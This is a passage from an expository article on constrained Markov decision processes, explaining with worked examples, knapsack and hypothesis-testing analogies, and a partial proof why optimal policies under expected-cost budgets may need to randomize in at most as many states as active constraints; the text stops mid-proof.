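# Why optimal constrained policies may require randomization

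## Constrained decision problems and kinds of policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world and collects a reward for each action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a budget that the agent must stay within on average. Without budgets, some rule that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal. Under a budget, an agent that chooses actions at random can do strictly better than every such rule. For example, if a fast option exceeds the budget and a slow one leaves much of it unused, choosing between them with the right probabilities uses exactly the budget on average.

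Such problems are common. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) mentions a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity, and a robot that must keep up a certain success rate while running cheaply. In both cases, stating a goal and a limit is easier than inventing one score that combines them.

### The model and the constrained problem

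An MDP has a set $S$ of states and, for each state $s$, a set $A(s)$ of available actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the system moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. The first state is drawn from an initial distribution $\mu$. Unless stated otherwise, there are finitely many states and actions, the agent knows all these quantities, and it observes the state at every step.

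A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Discounting can be read as impatience, but it is often more useful to read $\gamma$ as the probability that the process survives each step instead of stopping. Then $\gamma^t$ is the probability that the process is still running at step $t$, and the discounted sum is the expected total reward over a run of random length, which averages $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

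A CMDP has, besides the reward, $K$ costs $c_1,\dots,c_K$, which also depend on the state and the action. A policy $\pi$ is any rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Its expected discounted reward and costs are

$$V_0(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad V_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_k(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the initial state, the transitions and any coins that the agent itself tosses. The constrained problem is

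$$\text{maximize } V_0(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_k(\pi) \le d_k, \qquad k = 1,\dots,K.$$

The number $d_k$ is the budget for cost $k$. A policy is feasible if it keeps every budget, and optimal if no feasible policy has a higher $V_0$. A constraint is active if it holds with equality at the optimum, which means that the agent uses up that budget completely. (Many texts write the constraints as lower limits on further rewards instead of upper limits on costs. Changing the signs turns one form into the other.)

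Such a constraint limits the expected cost, which is the average over all possible runs, so a single run may well cost more than $d_k$. We state explicitly when a budget must hold in every run.

Because the constraint applies to an average over runs, the amount the agent may still spend after reaching a state also depends on what it would have spent in branches that did not occur. Constrained problems can therefore violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds in ordinary MDPs and states that the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that constraints on expected state-action frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates the principle, and that constraints on the individual sample path do not have this drawback. For the same reason, dynamic programming, the usual method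 for MDPs, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, usually cannot solve constrained problems directly. Feinberg and Shwartz, in their *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, call linear and convex programming the more natural tools. The initial distribution $\mu$ also matters more. An ordinary MDP has a single policy that is best from every starting point, but in a CMDP a change in $\mu$ can change which policy is best, or even which policies are feasible.

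### Kinds of policy

Policies differ in what the agent may take into account and in where chance enters.

A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, and the agent takes that action on every visit, regardless of the time step or what happened before. There are finitely many such policies. For example, ten states with three actions each give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ policies.

A randomized stationary policy gives each state $s$ a fixed probability distribution over its actions, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$. The agent draws an action independently at every visit, so it may turn left at a junction today and right at the same junction tomorrow. A deterministic policy is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

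The widest class is the history-dependent policies, whose distribution over actions at step $t$ may depend on the full history $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t$. For example, an agent could switch to the low-cost action after taking the high-cost one five times. Policies that depend only on the current state and time step are a special case. The agent in the constrained problem above may choose any history-dependent policy, so the problem's definition does not guarantee that an optimal policy is simple.

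In a mixture of deterministic policies, one random draw before the start selects a deterministic policy, which the agent then follows throughout the run. An observer would therefore see randomness in the agent's choices only by watching many runs.

Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, proved that mixtures do not add to the list. For any such initial draw, some history-dependent rule induces exactly the same probabilities on the whole process. An observer who knows the weights of the mixture but not the result of the draw can use the actions so far to compute how likely each deterministic policy is to be the one in force. A history-dependent agent that draws its next action with these updated weights produces every possible run with the same probability as the mixture.

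Authors name these classes differently, which causes confusion. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that there is no general agreement on whether "stationary" rules out randomization. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) uses "stationary policy" for a deterministic policy in the sense above, while Szepesvári allows stationary policies to be randomized.

### The occupancy measure

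With so many policies to choose from, it helps to have a compact description of what a policy does. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted number of times that each state-action pair occurs:

$$x_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Its entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Some authors, including Szepesvári, multiply it by $1-\gamma$ to make it a probability distribution, which makes no substantive difference.

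Every expected reward and cost is linear in this object. To see it, write the expectation at each step as a sum over state-action pairs and then exchange the two sums, which is legitimate because the costs are bounded and $\gamma < 1$:

$$V_k(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)\,c_k(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\,c_k(s,a).$$

Replacing $c_k$ with $r$ in the same line gives $V_0(\pi)$. Each total is the sum, over all pairs, of the pair's reward or cost times the expected number of times it occurs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward and the same expected costs, whatever the reward and cost functions are. They are interchangeable for the constrained problem, even if their behaviour looks quite different.

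A small example shows that different kinds of policy can have the same occupancy measure. Suppose there is one state, two actions called fast and slow, and $\gamma = 1/2$, so that the discounted number of steps is 2. The deterministic policy that always chooses fast has the occupancy measure $(2, 0)$, with fast listed first, and the one that always chooses slow has $(0, 2)$. An agent that chooses fast at the first step and slow at every later step also acts deterministically, but its choice depends on time. Its discounted count is 1 for fast and $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots = 1$ for slow, so its occupancy measure is $(1,1)$. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has the same occupancy measure.

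The match in this example is no accident. In a discounted problem, every occupancy measure that any policy can achieve is also the occupancy measure of some randomized stationary policy. The proof is constructive. Take an arbitrary policy $\pi$, however complicated its use of history, and let $m(s) = \sum_a x_\pi(s,a)$ be its expected discounted number of visits to $s$. Define a randomized stationary policy $\sigma$ by

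$$\sigma(a|s) = \frac{x_\pi(s,a)}{m(s)} \quad\text{where } m(s) > 0,$$

and in any way at all in states that $\pi$ never visits. The policy $\sigma$ chooses each action in the proportion in which $\pi$ chooses it overall. It remains to check that $\sigma$ visits the states equally often. Visits to a state come from two places, the start and the arrivals from other pairs one step earlier, so that

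$$m(s) = \mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} x_\pi(s',a')\,p(s|s',a') = \mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'} m(s') \sum_{a'}\sigma(a'|s')\,p(s|s',a').$$

The last expression depends on $\pi$ only through $m$. It is a system of linear equations in the visit counts, with the transition probabilities of $\sigma$ as coefficients. Because $\gamma < 1$, the system has exactly one solution. The visit counts of $\sigma$ satisfy the same system, so they equal $m$. Multiplying both sides of this equality by $\sigma(a|s)$ gives $x_\sigma(s,a) = x_\pi(s,a)$ for every pair. In the example above, the recipe yields $1/(1+1) = 1/2$, the fair coin.

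This result builds on an older one. *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) showed by a short induction over time that for any history-dependent rule, there is a rule that uses only the current state and time, possibly with randomization, and gives each state-action pair the same probability at every step. This is a stronger match than equal occupancy measures, but it requires a rule that can depend on time. A discounted problem depends only on the discounted sum of these probabilities over time, so the rule can ignore time as well. This last step relies on discounting. Derman and Strauch were interested in long-run frequencies, and they recall that in such problems the optimal rule under a linear constraint may not be a randomized stationary policy.

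The number of states matters less. Altman (1994) showed in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* that stationary policies are optimal for discounted constrained problems with countably many states and actions. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) uses the same matching of occupancy measures for states that may form a continuum. If the process ends after a fixed number of steps, each step has its own occupancy measure, as in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020), and the matching policy may depend on the step.

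The balance of visits above also works in the other direction. Denardo and colleagues describe the achievable occupancy measures as exactly the nonnegative solutions $x$ of

$$\sum_{a} x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} p(s|s',a')\,x(s',a') \qquad\text{for every } s.$$

The constrained problem is therefore a linear program that maximizes $\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the numbers $x(s,a)$, subject to these equations and to the $K$ budgets, which are linear inequalities in $x$. The unknowns are no longer decisions in time, and Borkar, in *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, describes this step as recasting an intrinsically dynamic problem as a static one. Dividing each entry of the optimal $x$ by its state's total gives the policy, which randomizes in any state where two or more actions have positive entries. Recent work on learning in CMDPs starts from the same program. *Achieving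 Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) represents policies by their occupancy measures because the optimal policy may be randomized. The amount of randomness can be small, since Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with $K$ constraints some optimal policy uses at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic one.

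### Why an unconstrained problem never needs a coin

Without budgets, the agent doesn't need to randomize, because the value of a random choice is an average of the values of its options, and an average is never larger than the largest number in it. If one action is worth 10 and another 6, choosing between them with a fair coin has a value of 8, so the agent does better by always taking the first. If both are worth 10, randomizing makes no difference.

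In a problem with many steps the argument needs a little more care, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does later. Let $\sigma$ be any randomized stationary policy, let $V^\sigma(s)$ be its expected discounted reward from state $s$, and let

$$Q^\sigma(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V^\sigma(s')$$

be the value of taking $a$ once and following $\sigma$ from then on. Then $V^\sigma(s) = \sum_a \sigma(a|s)\,Q^\sigma(s,a)$, which is an average, so some action in each state has a $Q^\sigma$ at least as large as $V^\sigma(s)$. Let $\varphi$ be the deterministic policy that picks such an action everywhere. Following $\varphi$ for one step and $\sigma$ afterwards is at least as good as following $\sigma$ throughout, from every state. But then following $\varphi$ for two steps is at least as good as following it for one, since the second step begins in a state where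 the same comparison holds. The agent can go on extending $\varphi$ in this way, and whatever is left of $\sigma$ after $n$ steps carries a weight of only $\gamma^n$. In the limit $\varphi$ alone is at least as good as $\sigma$. Randomized stationary policies reach everything that any policy can reach, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the best of these is optimal among all policies.

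The same fact follows from the geometry of occupancy measures. The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, and according to Denardo and colleagues its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Expected reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and a linear function on a polytope always attains its maximum at a corner, so without budgets some deterministic policy is optimal.

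The averaging argument does not account for cost. It replaces a random choice with the option that has the highest value, which may also have the highest cost. With a budget of 1 on expected cost, flipping a fair coin to choose between an option that costs 2 and one that costs 0 is feasible, but always choosing the option that costs 2 is not.

### Other reasons to randomize

An agent may also have reasons to randomize that are unrelated to a budget, such as facing an opponent who would exploit a pattern. In rock-paper-scissors, Szepesvári's example, a player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who notices, and only choosing uniformly at random leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

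Exploration is another reason to randomize. An agent that does not yet know the transitions or rewards has to try actions to learn about them, and choosing actions at random is one simple way to do so. Efroni and colleagues study CMDPs in this learning setting. Even after learning is over, an optimal policy under a budget may still need to randomize.

Missing memory or observation can have the same effect. Suppose a robot cannot tell two corridors apart, one with its exit on the left and the other on the right. If it always turns the same way, it may circle forever in one of them, but if it turns at random, it eventually gets out of both. By contrast, the agent in a CMDP sees the state, knows the model, faces no adversary and has unlimited memory.

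## Why the best deterministic policy can fall short

A budget and a single decision per run are enough to make a coin worthwhile.

### Three starts and one decision

An episode starts in one of three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$, each with probability 1/3. The agent sees the state and chooses a safe or risky action, which ends the episode. The safe action always has reward 0 and cost 0. The risky action has the following rewards and costs.

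| State | Reward of the risky action | Cost of the risky action | Reward per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| $s_2$ | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| $s_3$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The expected cost may be at most 1.5. Since there is only one decision, three numbers describe any policy completely, namely the probabilities $q_1, q_2, q_3$ of taking the risky action in each state. Each state occurs a third of the time, so the problem is

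$$\text{maximize } 3q_1 + 2q_2 + \tfrac23 q_3 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_1 + q_2 + \tfrac23 q_3 \le 1.5, \qquad 0 \le q_i \le 1.$$

A deterministic policy sets each $q_i$ to 0 or 1, which leaves eight possibilities.

| Takes the risk in | Expected cost | Expected reward | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no state | 0 | 0 | yes |
| $s_3$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | yes |
| $s_2$ | 1 | 2 | yes |
| $s_1$ | 1 | 3 | yes |
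| $s_2$ and $s_3$ | 1.67 | 2.67 | no |
| $s_1$ and $s_3$ | 1.67 | 3.67 | no |
| $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 2 | 5 | no |
| all three | 2.67 | 5.67 | no |

The best deterministic policy within the budget takes the risk only in $s_1$, for a reward of 3. It uses 1 of the 1.5 units and cannot use the rest, because also taking the risk in either of the other states would exceed the budget.

An agent that can randomize can use the remaining half unit. It always takes the risk in $s_1$ and takes it with probability 1/2 in $s_2$. The expected cost is $1 + \tfrac12 = 1.5$ and the expected reward is $3 + 1 = 4$, a third more than the best deterministic policy achieves.

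No policy does better than 4. A unit of expected cost brings the most reward in $s_1$, where it brings 3, but $s_1$ can absorb only one unit, since the agent cannot take the risk there more often than always. The other half unit brings at most 2 per unit, in $s_2$. The total is therefore at most $3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 4$. (The rate of 2 at which a little more budget would raise the reward is the constraint's multiplier.)

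### The knapsack parallel

The calculation above is the standard solution of the fractional knapsack problem. In that problem, a buyer with limited money chooses among goods, each with a price and a value, and may buy any fraction of each. The buyer does best by buying goods in order of value per unit of price until the money runs out, so only the last purchase can be a fraction. In the example, the goods are the risky actions in the three states. A good's price is the action's cost times 1/3, its value is the action's reward times 1/3, and buying half of it means taking the risky action with probability 1/2.

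Brown (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing*, illustrates the method with a hiker who has \$5 to spend on food. The options are crackers (\$1, 60 calories), a candy bar (\$2, 200 calories), potato chips (\$2, 160 calories), and a bag of nuts (\$3, 270 calories). Candy has the most calories per dollar, followed by nuts. One candy bar and one bag of nuts cost exactly \$5 and provide 470 calories, so the hiker has no reason to divide an item.

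If the shop has two candy bars, the hiker should buy both and spend the last dollar on a third of the nuts, for 490 calories. If the shop does not open bags, the best purchase is again one candy bar and the nuts, for 470. Rounding down the fractional solution leaves two candy bars and no nuts, for 400 calories, and spending the last dollar on crackers raises the total only to 460. The best purchase of whole goods can therefore differ from the fractional one in more than the divided item, which makes it harder to find. The knapsack problem with indivisible goods is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that finding an optimal deterministic policy under an expected-cost constraint is also NP-hard.

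### Corners and edges

The knapsack argument assumes a single decision, but a geometric version also covers problems with many steps. Each policy corresponds to a point on a graph, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. The occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Expected cost and reward are linear in the occupancy measure, so every policy's point is a weighted average of the deterministic policies' points. The achievable points therefore fill a polygon, and each of its corners is the point of a deterministic policy.

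In the three-start example the polygon is a hexagon. Six of the eight deterministic policies are at its corners. The other two, which take the risk only in $s_2$ or in both $s_1$ and $s_3$, lie inside. The upper boundary, where reward is highest for a given cost, runs through

$$(0,0) \;\to\; (1,3) \;\to\; (2,5) \;\to\; (2.67,\,5.67),$$

and the slopes of its three edges are 3, 2 and 1, the rewards per unit of cost in the order in which the buyer would choose them.

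The budget is a vertical line at 1.5, and the agent may choose any point on it or to its left. The highest such point is $(1.5, 4)$, the midpoint of the edge from $(1,3)$ to $(2,5)$. The policies at the two ends of this edge differ only in $s_2$, and the optimal policy randomizes there. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a more general result of Feinberg and Rothblum. With $K$ constraints, some optimal solution mixes $K+1$ deterministic policies, each of which differs from the next in exactly one state. With one constraint, even in longer problems, these are two policies that differ in a single state. The result applies to processes that eventually stop, which include discounted ones if $\gamma$ is the probability of surviving each step.

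Moving the budget line shows when the coin matters.

| Budget | Optimal reward | Where the optimal policy randomizes | Best deterministic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | $s_1$, risk with probability 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | nowhere | 3 |
| 1.5 | 4 | $s_2$, risk with probability 0.5 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 4.6 | $s_2$, risk with probability 0.8 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 5 | nowhere | 5 |
| 2.4 | 5.4 | $s_3$, risk with probability 0.6 | 5 |
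| 3 | 5.67 | nowhere | 5.67 |

As the budget increases, the optimal reward rises continuously along the polygon's boundary, while the best deterministic reward rises in steps. The two are equal at budgets of 0, 1 and 2, where the budget line passes through a corner, and from 2.67 upward, where the agent can take every risk without exceeding the budget. Because a polygon has finitely many corners, the line for a budget chosen for unrelated reasons usually won't pass through one.

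### When no coin is needed

Even if the budget line doesn't pass through a corner, no coin is needed when a deterministic policy lies where the line crosses an edge. Suppose the risky action in $s_3$ had a reward of 4 instead of 2. It would then earn a reward of 2 per unit of cost, the same as in $s_2$, and taking the risk in $s_1$ and $s_3$ would cost 5/3 (about 1.67) for a reward of about 4.33. This point lies on the line from $(1,3)$ to $(2,5)$, so this deterministic policy is optimal when the budget is exactly 5/3.

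Randomization is never needed when the budget is zero and no cost is negative. The agent then has to avoid every action with a positive cost, and every action that might lead to a state where it can't avoid one. Removing these actions leaves an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal deterministic policy.

Randomness in the environment can replace the coin. Suppose the agent in the three-start example also sees the exact time at which the episode starts, and that the number of seconds is equally likely to be odd or even and has no effect on anything else. The rule "in $s_2$, take the risk if the number is even" achieves 4 at a cost of 1.5, and it is deterministic because the number of seconds is part of the state. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* proves a more general result. If the initial distribution and the transition probabilities are atomless, meaning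 that no single state has positive probability, then a deterministic stationary policy is optimal under the paper's general assumptions. Sorting a continuous quantity into a few categories can therefore make randomization necessary when it was not needed in the finer model.

### The right coin depends on where episodes start

In the three-start example, the probability 1/2 in $s_2$ depends on how often each state occurs. If $s_1$ occurred half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, taking the risk in $s_1$ would use up the whole budget, and the agent would never randomize.

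A two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives this dependence as a formula. The agent starts in state L (left) with probability $\beta$ and in state R (right) otherwise. In L it can stay or move to R, and in R it can only stay. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. Moving from L to R has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Staying in R has a reward of 1 and a cost of $-1$, a credit that can offset costs in other episodes. Staying in L has neither reward nor cost. The budget is 0, so the expected cost of moving from L can't exceed the expected credit from starting in R.

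Let $p$ be the probability that the agent stays when it is in L. Then

$$V_0 = \beta(1-p) + (1-\beta) = 1 - \beta p, \qquad V_1 = \beta(1-p) - (1-\beta) \le 0.$$

The reward falls as $p$ rises, so the agent wants the smallest $p$ that the budget allows. If $\beta$ is at most 1/2, the credits cover every move and $p = 0$ is optimal. If $\beta$ is larger, solving the constraint for $p$ gives

$$p^* = \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}.$$

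The optimal probability of staying is 1/3 at $\beta = 0.6$ and 3/4 at $\beta = 0.8$. Even an agent already in L needs to know $\beta$, because $\beta$ determines how many credits the other episodes supply.

A coin with the wrong bias can put the agent over budget or reduce what it earns. If the agent stays with probability 1/3 but $\beta$ is really 0.8, its expected cost is $0.8 \cdot \tfrac23 - 0.2 \approx 0.33$, which exceeds the budget of 0. If it stays with probability 3/4 but $\beta$ is really 0.6, its expected cost is 0.25 below the budget, and it earns 0.55 instead of the 0.8 it could earn.

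Tercan and Ozay (2025) study this problem in general in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Whenever the initial distribution changes, a user has to solve the constrained MDP again, which can take too long when decisions are urgent. Tercan and Ozay use the old solution to derive upper bounds on the new optimum, so that the user can judge whether solving again is worthwhile. In the two-state example, their bound based on the solution for $\beta = 0.8$ is $2(1-\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.6$, the bound is 0.8 and the old policy's reward is 0.55, so the old policy falls short of the optimum by at most 0.25.

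Tercan and Ozay also use the fact that the optimal value is concave in the initial distribution, which means that the optimum for a mixture of starts is at least the average of the optima for the separate starts. An agent can always solve the problem separately for each start, and if it stays within the budget from each one, it also stays within the budget on average. With a mixture, it can also exceed the budget from one start if it stays far enough below it from another. In the two-state example, the optimum is 0 if every episode starts in L and 1 if every episode starts in R. At $\beta = 0.6$ the average of these is 0.4, but the optimum for the mixture is 0.8.

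This difference is also what we lose by requiring a policy to keep to the budget for every initial distribution. Such a policy must keep to it even when every episode starts in L, so it must always stay in L. It earns $1-\beta$, which for $\beta$ above 1/2 is half of what the optimal policy earns. As Szepesvári points out, a policy can be optimal from each starting state but not for a distribution over them.

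### How much a deterministic policy can lose

The two-state example has only two deterministic policies. Always moving earns 1 but exceeds the budget when $\beta$ is greater than 1/2. Always staying meets the budget and earns $1-\beta$, while the optimal randomized policy earns $2(1-\beta)$, so the best deterministic policy falls short by $1-\beta$.

Szepesvári concludes that the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.51. The best policy without a budget earns 1, and the worst earns 0.49. The optimal policy under the budget stays in L only about 4% of the time and earns 0.98, but the only feasible deterministic policy is the worst one. The loss is therefore 0.49, which is 96% of the 0.51 difference between the best and worst policies, and this share approaches 100% as $\beta$ falls toward 1/2.

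With one constraint, the loss from using only deterministic policies is always less than the full range of returns. If a randomized policy within the budget earned as much as the best unconstrained policy, every deterministic policy in the corresponding average would earn that much too. At least one of them would cost no more than the average, so it would be feasible and the loss would be zero.

Two constraints remove this protection. Suppose a policy makes a single decision among actions A, B and C, and there are two kinds of cost, each with a budget of 1. Actions A and B both have a reward of 1, but A uses 2 units of the first cost and B uses 2 units of the second. Action C has no reward and no cost. Choosing between A and B by a fair coin flip gives a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit of each cost on average. Always choosing A or always choosing B exceeds a budget, so the best deterministic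 policy is to choose C, which gives a reward of 0. The difference between the two policies is the entire range of possible rewards. If C is not available, no deterministic policy is feasible, although the coin flip still is.

These are worst cases, and the geometry also bounds the loss. With one constraint, the optimum lies on an edge between a deterministic policy within the budget and one that exceeds it. The best deterministic policy earns at least as much as the one within the budget, so if the optimum gives weight $w$ to the other, the loss is at most $w$ times the difference in reward between the two. In the three-start example this bound is $\tfrac12(5-3) = 1$, which is the actual loss. With a budget of 1.8 the bound is 1.6 but the loss is only 0.93, because taking the risk in $s_1$ and $s_3$ stays within the budget and earns more than taking it in $s_1$ alone.

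The loss is thus small when the action in any single state has little effect on the expected reward. If there were a thousand equally likely starting states instead of three, with rewards still no higher than 9, changing the action in one state would change the expected reward by at most 0.009. The loss could not exceed that amount.

*Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) measures how much reward agents lose when they are not allowed to randomize, in problems where they see the state only through imperfect signals. The loss was negligible in most instances but substantial in some. The paper suggests why two of its test problems differ. In a small grid world, an agent that cannot randomize may only have to take a longer path. In a problem where a robot looks for valuable rocks, the robot may be unable to check a rock,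 and then it may not be able to sample that rock at all. These results need not carry over to agents that see the state directly, but in both settings the loss plausibly depends on how important the choice is that the agent has to give up.

### The same coin in a statistical test

Statisticians met this problem before the theory of CMDPs existed. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson asked how to maximize the probability of detecting a real signal (the test's power) while limiting the probability of a false alarm (its size).

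Brown considers a coin that is either fair or lands heads with probability 0.8. A statistician sees ten tosses and decides whether to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The table lists the most important outcomes.

| Heads | Probability if fair | Probability if biased | Ratio of biased to fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.1074 | 110 |
| 9 | 0.0098 | 0.2684 | 27.5 |
| 8 | 0.0439 | 0.3020 | 6.9 |
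| 7 | 0.1172 | 0.2013 | 1.7 |

This is a CMDP with one decision. The state is the number of heads, and the initial distribution is its distribution under a fair coin. Rejecting has a cost of 1 and a reward equal to the ratio in the last column. The expected cost is the size of the test. The expected reward is its power, because multiplying the ratio by the probability under a fair coin gives the probability under a biased one.

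The knapsack method therefore applies. The statistician ranks the outcomes by their ratio and rejects in that order until the budget runs out. With a size of 5%, rejecting at 9 or 10 heads uses 1.07% and leaves 3.93%. Including 8 heads would use another 4.39%, which is too much, so the statistician rejects at 8 heads with probability

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.01074}{0.04395} \approx 0.89.$$

The power of this test is $0.376 + 0.89 \cdot 0.302 \approx 0.65$. Without randomization, a test that rejects at 9 or 10 heads has a power of 0.38.

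Rejecting at 8 or 10 heads but not at 9 does slightly better. This test has a size of 4.5% and a power of 0.41, and no other deterministic rule based on the number of heads has more than negligibly higher power. But it is hard to defend because 9 heads are stronger evidence of bias than 8. A statistician can instead use the order of the tosses, picking in advance 40 of the 45 equally likely sequences with 8 heads and rejecting on those, as well as at 9 or 10 heads. This test has a size of 4.98% and a power of 0.64. The order gives no information about the bias, so it acts as a source of randomness already in the data, like the number of seconds in the earlier example.

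*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) explains the ratio in economic terms. At a fixed price for false alarms, a test should include an outcome if the power it adds is worth more than the false alarms it adds. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the inverted ratio as the price of power, measured in size. A footnote in *The Shadow Price of Power* calls the cases where randomized tests help "boring, merely-technical complications". That is fair for continuous data, where a single outcome has probability zero, and for large samples, where it usually has very little. With ten tosses, however, the choice at 8 heads accounts for much of the test's power.

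Few statisticians randomize in practice, and those who want as much power as possible without randomizing have to solve the knapsack problem with indivisible goods. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) does this for trials that compare success rates in two groups, choosing the outcomes at which to reject to maximize average power. These tests had more power than Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, with differences of up to 35%. Computing the test for a trial with 300 participants took about two hours.

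## The theorem that bounds the number of randomizations

In the three-start example, the agent had one budget and needed to randomize in one of the three states. In a problem of any size, an agent never needs to randomize in more states than it has budgets. With three budgets and a million states, for example, it needs to randomize in at most three of them.

### What the theorem counts

The theorem applies to discounted CMDPs with finitely many states and actions in which at least one policy satisfies every constraint. Any such problem has an optimal randomized stationary policy with no more randomizations than active constraints.

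The number of randomizations of a policy $\sigma$ is

$$\sum_{s\ \text{visited}} \Big(\big|\{a : \sigma(a|s) > 0\}\big| - 1\Big).$$

A state adds 0 to this sum if the agent always takes the same action there, 1 if it randomizes between two actions, and 2 if it randomizes among three. A policy can assign any single action to states the agent never reaches without changing the agent's reward or costs.

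Every state in which the agent randomizes adds at least 1 to the number of randomizations, so there are at most as many such states as active constraints. This bound on states is weaker than the bound on actions, because it alone would allow an agent with one constraint to randomize over ten actions in a single state, when two are enough. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) describes the optimal policy under one constraint as randomizing between two actions in at most one state.

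With two active constraints, the agent may need to randomize between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in one state. The second case arises in the earlier example with actions A, B and C if both budgets are 0.8 instead of 1. A uses 2 units of one cost and B uses 2 units of the other, so the agent can choose each at most 40% of the time. The only optimal policy takes A and B with probability 0.4 each and C, which uses neither cost, with probability 0.2. This counts as two randomizations.

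If several policies are optimal, one may use up a budget that another does not, so the theorem compares a policy's randomizations with the budgets that the same policy uses up. A policy can use up at most $K$ budgets, and many texts state the theorem with $K$ instead. The sharper count matters when some budgets are generous. If the agent has ten budgets but only one is ever used up, one randomization is enough.

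### The proof

The proof counts the positive entries of an optimal occupancy measure. It starts from the linear program of the first section:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s',a'} p(s|s',a')\,x(s',a') = \mu(s) && \text{for every state } s,\\
& \sum_{s,a} c_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d_k && \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K,\\
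& x(s,a) \ge 0 && \text{for every pair } (s,a).
\end{aligned}$$

The equations in the second line are the flow equations, one per state. The solutions are the occupancy measures that stay within every budget, and they form a polytope. This polytope is nonempty by assumption, so the reward attains its maximum at a corner. Let $x^*$ be an optimal corner.

The corners of the uncut polytope correspond to deterministic policies, but the cuts create new corners, which can correspond to randomized policies. The proof uses only one property of a corner, that it never lies halfway between two other points of the polytope.

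Let $P$ be the set of state-action pairs with $x^*(s,a) > 0$, let $V$ be the set of states that occur in $P$ (the visited states), and let $m$ be the number of active budgets, meaning those that $x^*$ uses up. Each pair $(s,a)$ in $P$ has a column of coefficients in the program. The column contains the pair's coefficient in the flow equation of each state $j$ and the number $c_k(s,a)$ for each active budget $k$. The flow coefficient is $1 - \gamma p(s|s,a)$ if $j = s$ and $-\gamma p(j|s,a)$ otherwise.

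These columns are linearly independent. Suppose they were not. Then there would be numbers $y(s,a)$, not all zero, such that multiplying each column in $P$ by its $y(s,a)$ and adding the results gives zero in every row. Set $y$ to zero outside $P$ and consider the two points

$$x^* + \varepsilon y \qquad\text{and}\qquad x^* - \varepsilon y$$

for a small $\varepsilon > 0$. Both satisfy the flow equations, because adding a multiple of $y$ doesn't change their left-hand sides. For the same reason, both use exactly as much of each active budget as $x^*$ does. The other budgets have some slack, which is enough if $\varepsilon$ is small. The entries of $x^*$ in $P$ are positive and stay positive under a small change, and the remaining entries stay at zero. Both points therefore lie in the polytope, and $x^*$ is halfway between them, which is impossible for a corner.

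A set of linearly independent columns can't have more members than it has rows with a nonzero entry. There are $|S| + m$ rows in all, but the rows of unvisited states contain only zeros. To see this, let $j$ be a state that the agent never visits. Its flow equation reads

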